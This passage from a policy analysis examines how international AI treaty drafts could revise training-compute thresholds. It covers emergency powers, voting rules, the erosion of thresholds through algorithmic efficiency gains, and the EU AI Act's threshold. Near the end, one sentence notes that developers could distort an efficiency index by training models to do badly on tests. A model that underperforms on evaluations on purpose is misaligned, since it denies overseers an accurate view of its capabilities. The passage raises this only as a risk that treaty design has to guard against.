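Neither draft prevents the official from issuing the same change again on day 31. The council can dismiss the official, but this requires a two-thirds majority in the September draft and presumably the agreement of both governments in the November draft. Under the November draft, a council member might also be able to veto an emergency change on its first day, since each member can veto the technical body's decisions. That would be a strong safeguard, but it is hard to reconcile with the provision that such changes "remain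 in effect for thirty days". A drafter should forbid reissuing an emergency change without the council's approval and state whether a veto applies during the 30 days.

The emergency power also lets officials loosen rules as well as tighten them. An official could raise the training limit if, for example, one party urgently wanted a more capable model for defence against cyberattacks. Developers may lose a month of work if the limit is lowered by mistake, but if it is raised by mistake, someone may train a dangerous model in that month, and the model will still exist after the old limit is restored. The power should therefore allow officials only to tighten rules.

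Even a stricter rule can be impractical at this speed. Scher and colleagues suggest that the cluster limit might one day have to fall from 16 H100s to 8. If the head of the technical body made that change overnight, a university with ten H100s in its own building would be in breach the next morning. The draft gives states 120 days to find and move such clusters when the agreement first takes effect, but provides no such period after a change. The university might finish moving its chips just as the new limit lapsed. An emergency order to stop certain uses of the chips would be easier to obey, and to reverse, than an order to move them.

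National law is another obstacle, as it was for the Novichok listings. A 30-day change would usually expire before officials had drafted a rule to implement it, so it could bind companies in time only where national statutes adopt treaty changes automatically.

### Speed and resistance to weaker limits

Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can act quickly. Training efficiency usually improves at a fairly steady rate, which would allow for scheduled revisions, but it can also jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result to about a seventh, as much as two years of ordinary progress. A year-long amendment procedure might respond too late to another such jump.

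Good evidence matters as much as speed, and both drafts provide a way to gather it. Article XIII of the September draft, which the November draft largely repeats, lets the international body test models trained within the limits to find out whether the limits are still safe. The nuclear annexes have no equivalent provision. Regular tests would give the body reasons to propose changes before an emergency arose.

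The other main argument for the November design is that it resists pressure to weaken the limits, since neither the United States nor China can raise them alone. This is a real advantage over the September draft. But a fixed limit offers less safety as algorithms improve, so a government that wanted looser controls could block every reduction and wait.

Another provision of the November draft reduces this problem by requiring inspectors from both countries to approve each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so either country can refuse. If China thought that runs of 5 × 10²³ FLOP had become dangerous, it could reject them one by one without changing the treaty. The September draft treated 30 days of silence from the international agency as approval, unless the agency asked for more time. Neither draft requires approval for runs below 10²² FLOP, so a deadlock over those runs would leave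 no remedy.

A treaty could instead let either government lower a limit alone but require both to agree before raising it. This would help keep the limits up to date, but either government could use the power to hurt the other's companies. Requiring published test results and an expiry date for each reduction would discourage such misuse while still letting either government update the limits.

### States without a vote

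Governments outside the council would have good reason to object to the November draft. Britain, France and Russia lose the permanent seats they had in the September draft. The Netherlands might have a stronger complaint. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. Under the November draft, selling such equipment from one party to another requires the council's consensus, so the United States and China could stop a Dutch company from selling to a German one.

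Excluded governments would also have less information. The technical body must share everything it receives with the United States and China, but it may give the other parties no more than a summary of its tests on AI models. Excluded governments would therefore have to accept changes based on evidence they could not check.

A state that disliked a change could leave, but it would have to give 12 months' notice, claim that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It would remain exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. These conditions make sense for a state that wants to leave and build superintelligence, but they are much harder to defend when a state objects to an amendment on which it had no vote.

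Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that the council can admit other powerful states. Selected parties could join its discussions, and only council members would pay the regular budget. Members would also keep access to AI chips, which non-members would lose. The argument from speed is persuasive for thresholds, because a limit may need to change within weeks, but it hardly applies to amendments of the core articles, which should be rare and slow. The draft could let the two governments change the thresholds but require a majority of all parties for an amendment, which would also restore the difference between the tiers.

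### The risk of overreach

The emergency power worries people for a different reason when it applies to research. The September draft restricts any improvement in the methods used to create frontier models, as well as research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. The November draft covers only work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and it expressly permits applied research in fields such as medicine. But "materially" leaves more to officials' judgement, and the same division of the technical body both interprets and modifies the categories, so it could avoid the council's veto by calling a change a clarification.

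The November draft also adds a list of approved training techniques, the only ones developers may use for runs above 10²² FLOP. A delay in adding to this list burdens developers by keeping a harmless technique illegal, whereas a delay in adding to the chemical schedules leaves a dangerous substance undeclared. Adding a technique can therefore safely take longer than removing one.

Scher and colleagues accept that officials might impose misguided restrictions and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could leave a few people in control of an overwhelmingly powerful technology. They also suggest narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency as safeguards. The comparison with an uncontrolled race may justify an agreement, but not every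 power in it, and the revision clauses contain few of those safeguards.

The council's veto is the main check on the technical body, and it protects the interests of two governments. A physicist in Brazil whose work became illegal overnight could not use it. Neither draft requires the head of the international body to publish an emergency change or explain it, although states must penalise people who break the research rules. Two additions would take almost no time: the official could publish each change with a short explanation, and states could promise not to punish anyone for work done before publication.

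## Matching AI provisions to procedures: a worked example

The faster AI training efficiency improves, the faster a treaty must be able to change its compute threshold. Researchers have estimated the rate of improvement, so drafters can compare it with the time each amendment procedure takes.

### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every *h* months. After *t* months, a developer who stays just under a fixed threshold can train a model whose capability would have required 2^(*t*/*h*) times as much compute at the start.

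If *h* = 8 and a change takes 600 days (19.7 months), as the Novichok listings did, the factor is about 5.5. By then, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow models that once needed 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To keep out the same models, the parties would have to cut the threshold to about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 study and corresponds to a 2.83-fold gain each year, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) notes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year, but from the price of running open models, a related but different quantity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

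Some newer estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho estimates the gain at around tenfold a year when training after the main run is included. Ho's 80 percent interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches its figure by subjectively weighting the trends at different levels of capability.

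The table shows the erosion factor for four delays, using Ho's best guess, both ends of Ho's interval and the eight-month estimate.

| Delay | 2× a year (*h* = 12) | 2.83× a year (*h* = 8) | 10× a year (*h* = 3.6) | 50× a year (*h* = 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (emergency power in the AI drafts) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 360 days (chemical weapons timetable) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 9.7 | 47 |
| 600 days (Novichok listings) | 3.1 | 5.5 | 44 | 620 |
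| 27 months (Kigali Amendment) | 4.8 | 10 | 180 | 6,600 |

A one-year procedure would be adequate at the slowest of these rates and almost useless at the fastest. Drafters can gain time by setting the threshold below the level they consider dangerous. A tenfold margin lasts about 27 months if *h* is 8, 12 months at Ho's best guess, and 7 months at fiftyfold a year. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP partly to leave such a margin.

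### Why the estimates differ, and what the formula omits

Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach top scores on the benchmarks used to compare them. As a result, some trend lines rest on a handful of models, and a few imply absurd gains, such as 30,000-fold a year. Ho's earlier work assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, a critic showed that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. Ho still considers a gain of "several times per year" likely, because different methods point to it.

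A treaty might itself slow the erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the measured progress came from using such designs in ever larger runs, a cap on the size of runs would remove part of that progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the same point about past gains. But negotiators should not count on a slowdown. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below any proposed treaty limit, and developers could still improve their training data under a cap. Progress could also speed up if AI systems take over more of the research, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns.

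The formula also leaves out compute spent after training. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that such techniques can greatly change a model's risk without further training. Suppose they improve a model as much as ten times the training compute would. Combined with 600 days of erosion at *h* = 8, that improvement would let a model trained at the threshold match one that originally needed 55 times as much training compute.

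Lowering the training threshold is a crude remedy for this, because the same model can be harmless on one chip and dangerous on ten thousand. According to *Beyond Training*, no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to the compute used to run a model. A treaty that already requires monitoring of large chip clusters could add such a duty, but drafters would need to write it as a limit separate from the training threshold.

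### The European Union's power to change its threshold

The EU's AI Act is regional law, not a treaty, but it includes a threshold that can be amended by a simplified procedure. Under the current text, given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties to assess and reduce risks. The Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, which changes non-essential parts of a law without new legislation.

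Governments began asking for a change soon after the Act passed. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). By April the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

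The EU amended other parts of the Act in May 2026, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline records, but the consolidated text of 27 July still had the 10²⁵ threshold. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

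The AI Act had then been in force for almost two years. With *h* = 8, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen to an eighth, so a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability should have dropped to about 1.3 × 10²⁴. But the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A threshold meant to catch only the leading models should therefore have risen 25-fold, to 2.5 × 10²⁶, which is about 200 times the capability-based threshold.

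Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend a threshold of 10²⁶ in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They argue that regulators can examine only a limited number of models, perhaps the 10 to 20 most advanced, and that many older models above 10²⁵ probably pose no systemic risk. Their projections for the number of models that would exceed 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. They also note that society may learn to defend itself against a capability that was once dangerous.

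This reasoning suits a law that requires companies to evaluate their best models. A treaty that bans training because the result could be catastrophic has to base its threshold on the danger, regardless of how capable the leading models are. Its drafters should state that purpose next to the threshold, or the parties will disagree about whether an update should raise or lower it.

The Act also has a safeguard that a treaty could borrow. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so an outdated threshold does less damage. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

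### An illustrative table

The following example is illustrative, and negotiators could reasonably choose differently. It assumes a treaty that bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP and has a governing body of 15 states, including the United States and China.

| Provision | Harm a wrong change could do | How soon a change may be needed | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | Very high: could empty the ban of meaning | Decades, if ever | Full amendment |
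| Definition of AI | High: could exempt a whole kind of system | Years | Full amendment; governing body can change a list of exempt uses |
| Compute threshold | High if raised, moderate if lowered | Months, or weeks after a breakthrough | 8 of 15 votes to lower; 12, including the United States and China, to raise; emergency cuts |
| FLOP counting rule | High: can loosen the threshold without changing the number | Months | Same votes as the threshold |
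| Chip-cluster size | High if raised; costly to owners if lowered | Months, plus time to move chips | Same votes as the threshold, with both limits reviewed together |
| Restricted research | High in both directions | Weeks to months | 8 votes to add, 12 to remove; emergency additions that lapse |
| Inspection rights | High: could hide violations or expose secrets | Years | Full amendment; no-objection procedure for new equipment |
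| Voting rules | Very high: they control every other row | Rarely | Full amendment |
| Reporting forms | Low | Any time | No-objection procedure |

The definition of AI is in a core article because it has to cover methods that nobody has invented yet. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition may be too broad, since it might include spellcheckers. But they worry that a ban confined to machine learning would encourage developers to look for other routes to superintelligence. A broad definition with a revisable list of exemptions deals with both problems, as long as adding an exemption takes as many votes as raising the threshold.

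The counting rule can determine whether a training run is legal, so a purely technical procedure may not suit it. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model and another 6 × 10²⁴ to generate its training data with a second model. The run is illegal only if the rule counts both. Even an agreed rule leaves some uncertainty about the total. Inspectors can estimate it from records of chip use, or by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, which is as much as eight months of efficiency gains when *h* = 8.

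Published proposals also differ on cluster size. *How to Catch a GPU* compares thresholds for monitoring or licensing, which range from 16 H100s (about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second) to 10¹⁸ operations a second, about 60 times as much. As chips get cheaper, more people can own a cluster of a given capacity, so a limit that is easy to monitor in the first year may cover too many sites a few years later.

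Reporting forms need some protection too. Deleting the field for chip serial numbers would make smuggling harder to detect, so the secretariat should not be able to change a form if a state objects.

### A new training method

Suppose a laboratory publishes a method that cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a seventh, an improvement on the scale of the one the transformer brought. The head of the secretariat uses the emergency power to lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the governing body then has 30 days to confirm the change with eight votes.

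Some training runs will already be under way, because a large run typically takes two to six months. If developers are allowed to finish them under the old limit, they can switch to the new method halfway through and end up with a model far beyond what the parties meant to allow. The treaty should therefore pause every run that has passed the new limit or is due to pass it, and let inspectors decide which ones can continue. Developers will object that idle chips are expensive, so the treaty should require inspectors to decide within days.

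A lower threshold would not help if the new method spread training over many small sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are harmless. Spreading the work undermines the first condition. The paper suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which clusters must be monitored, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers.

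The governing body in this example could vote to reduce the permitted cluster size. But a memory limit would be a new kind of restriction, so adding one would require a full amendment under a rule like the Montreal Protocol's. Drafters could include a memory limit from the start, set too high to affect anyone, and let the governing body lower it later. Legislatures might fairly complain that they were approving a restriction without knowing how strict it would become. Stating in the core articles how low the limit could go would address part of that complaint.

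### A threshold found too loose

In this case there is no breakthrough. Inspectors test a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is legal, and find that it can do something the parties consider dangerous.

Cutting the threshold to just under 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would leave the treaty out of date almost at once. If the next review is 12 months away and *h* is 8, the same capability will need only 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by then, or 8 × 10²³ at Ho's best guess. The governing body should base the threshold on the compute needed at the end of the review period, then halve it to allow for errors in measuring compute, which gives a limit between 4 × 10²³ and 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

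More frequent reviews make a looser limit possible, so developers would have good reason to support them. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the EU threshold twice a year. With six months between reviews, the same calculation gives a limit between 1.3 × 10²⁴ and 2.4 × 10²⁴.

A new threshold applies to future training, so it doesn't cover the model that inspectors have already tested, which the developer still has. The governing body needs a separate power, similar to the EU's power of designation, to place a particular model under control because of what it can do. That decision concerns one developer and rests on test results, so the governing body could make it within days, with a right of appeal afterwards.

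### A party seeking relaxation

A request to relax a limit may resemble the one from France and Germany. Suppose a government asks to raise the treaty's threshold to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, arguing that the limit is holding back its companies and that newer safety methods have made larger models less dangerous. The proposal fails because it gets nine votes and needs 12, including those of the United States and China.

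The government may then propose leaving computer-generated training data out of the count, exempting models for medical use, or doubling the size limit for unmonitored clusters. Each proposal sounds more technical than raising the threshold. The treaty should therefore apply an effect test, under which any change that would allow previously prohibited training requires the same vote as raising the threshold.

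The secretariat could check a new counting rule by applying it to the training runs that developers declared in the past year. If a run that was over the limit falls below it, the rule is a relaxation. Few developers will have planned a run they knew to be illegal, so the secretariat should also test hypothetical runs designed to exploit the new wording.

The request may have merit, and a treaty that can never loosen a limit will lose support. The parties could assess the request by permitting a single run at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a monitored facility, with tests before anyone else can use the model. Such a permit might sensibly require ten votes, fewer than raising the limit would. Otherwise, a government that wants one exception has a reason to seek a looser rule for everyone, which was a fault in the September 2025 draft. But a supervised run still creates the model, so this route is unsuitable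 if the feared capability could be dangerous during testing.

### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

The table requires fewer votes to lower the threshold than to raise it because a limit set too low delays developers, while one set too high may let someone build a model that nobody can recall. An emergency power should only tighten rules for the same reason. Requiring the same number of votes for both changes would also favour governments that want weaker controls, since they could wait for the limit to become less effective.

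The obvious objection is that mistakes become hard to reverse. Suppose eight states vote to lower the threshold and seven vote against. If four of the eight later change their minds, 11 states want to restore the old threshold, but they need 12 votes. The remaining four can therefore block a change that most of the governing body wants. The Wassenaar Arrangement's entry on intrusion software shows that an overbroad control can hamper defensive work while governments negotiate a correction.

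Governments will foresee this and may vote against a reasonable cut because they doubt they could undo it. An expiry date would help. A cut that passes with eight votes could lapse after a year unless ten states confirm it, so supporters would have to produce better evidence in the meantime. If the cut lapsed, the old number would return, although improved algorithms would by then have made that number less safe. For a dangerous technology, it would be better to let the governing body renew the cut once with eight votes.

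A group of states without leading AI companies could lower the threshold with little burden on themselves, and the United States or China might leave the treaty in response. Requiring at least one of those two governments to support each cut would reduce this risk, though either could still join smaller states in a vote aimed at the other's companies.

### Letting a body move the number within a range

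The core articles could set a range, say from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and let the governing body choose any threshold inside it. Legislatures would then know the strictest and loosest limits they were approving. The range also reduces the constitutional worry about handing lawmaking to an international body, because it limits the body's discretion.

The range might not last long. If the threshold starts at 10²⁵ and falls as fast as efficiency improves, it reaches 10²³ after 53 months with *h* = 8. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it takes 24 months, and at fiftyfold about 14. After that, the parties would need a full amendment to lower the threshold further, just when small training runs had become dangerous.

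Drafters could widen the range, but a floor low enough to last would give legislatures less protection. A range from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁵ would hardly limit the governing body, and a threshold at the lower end would bring student projects under the treaty. Only a full amendment should raise the upper bound, because that bound protects everyone from a dangerous relaxation of controls. The parties could let a review conference lower the floor, which protects researchers and small companies from excessive control, by a large-majority vote.

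Developers need to plan within the range as well. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding projections of future thresholds. A treaty body could announce, for example, that it expects a limit between 3 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. A developer could then avoid starting a six-month run that might become illegal before it finished. Less careful developers could also use the projection to rush runs through before the limit changes, so the body should keep the power to act earlier.

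### Indexing the threshold to measurements

An index would change the threshold automatically, without a vote. Erben and colleagues discuss the option of setting it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest known training run. They warn that developers could not plan far ahead, that leading companies might disclose or withhold information to influence the threshold, and that the index would not account for improvements in efficiency.

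This index would not work under a ban. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and the largest run in the following year is just below it. The index then sets a new threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the largest run in the year after that is just below the new threshold, the threshold drops to 10²³ FLOP. It would fall tenfold every year whether or not the danger had changed. If the index used the largest run in history instead, the threshold would never fall.

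An index based on efficiency would at least track the right quantity. Each year, experts would estimate *h*, and the threshold would fall by a factor of 2^(12/*h*). But given Ho's interval for the yearly gain, the new threshold could be anywhere from 2 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would then argue about the estimate instead of the threshold, and could present a political dispute as a statistical one.

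Better data may not settle the matter soon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar amounts of compute on a common capability scale, and its estimates of yearly improvement range from 0.1 to 1.6 units. Developers could also distort an index by training models to do badly on the relevant tests or by keeping their most efficient methods secret.

A fixed schedule would be simpler and harder to manipulate. The treaty could cut the threshold to a third of its previous value every year unless the governing body voted for a different figure. A threshold of 10²⁵ would fall to 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. The rate would sometimes be wrong, but the limit would no longer erode when the governing body was deadlocked. States that want looser rules would have to win a vote to stop each cut.

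Some governments would refuse to sign a treaty that became stricter every year by default, especially if they expect efficiency gains to slow. The drafters could end the schedule after five years, or suspend it whenever tests of models just below the threshold found nothing dangerous. Inspectors from more than one country would have to run those tests, since a developer or its government would benefit from finding nothing.
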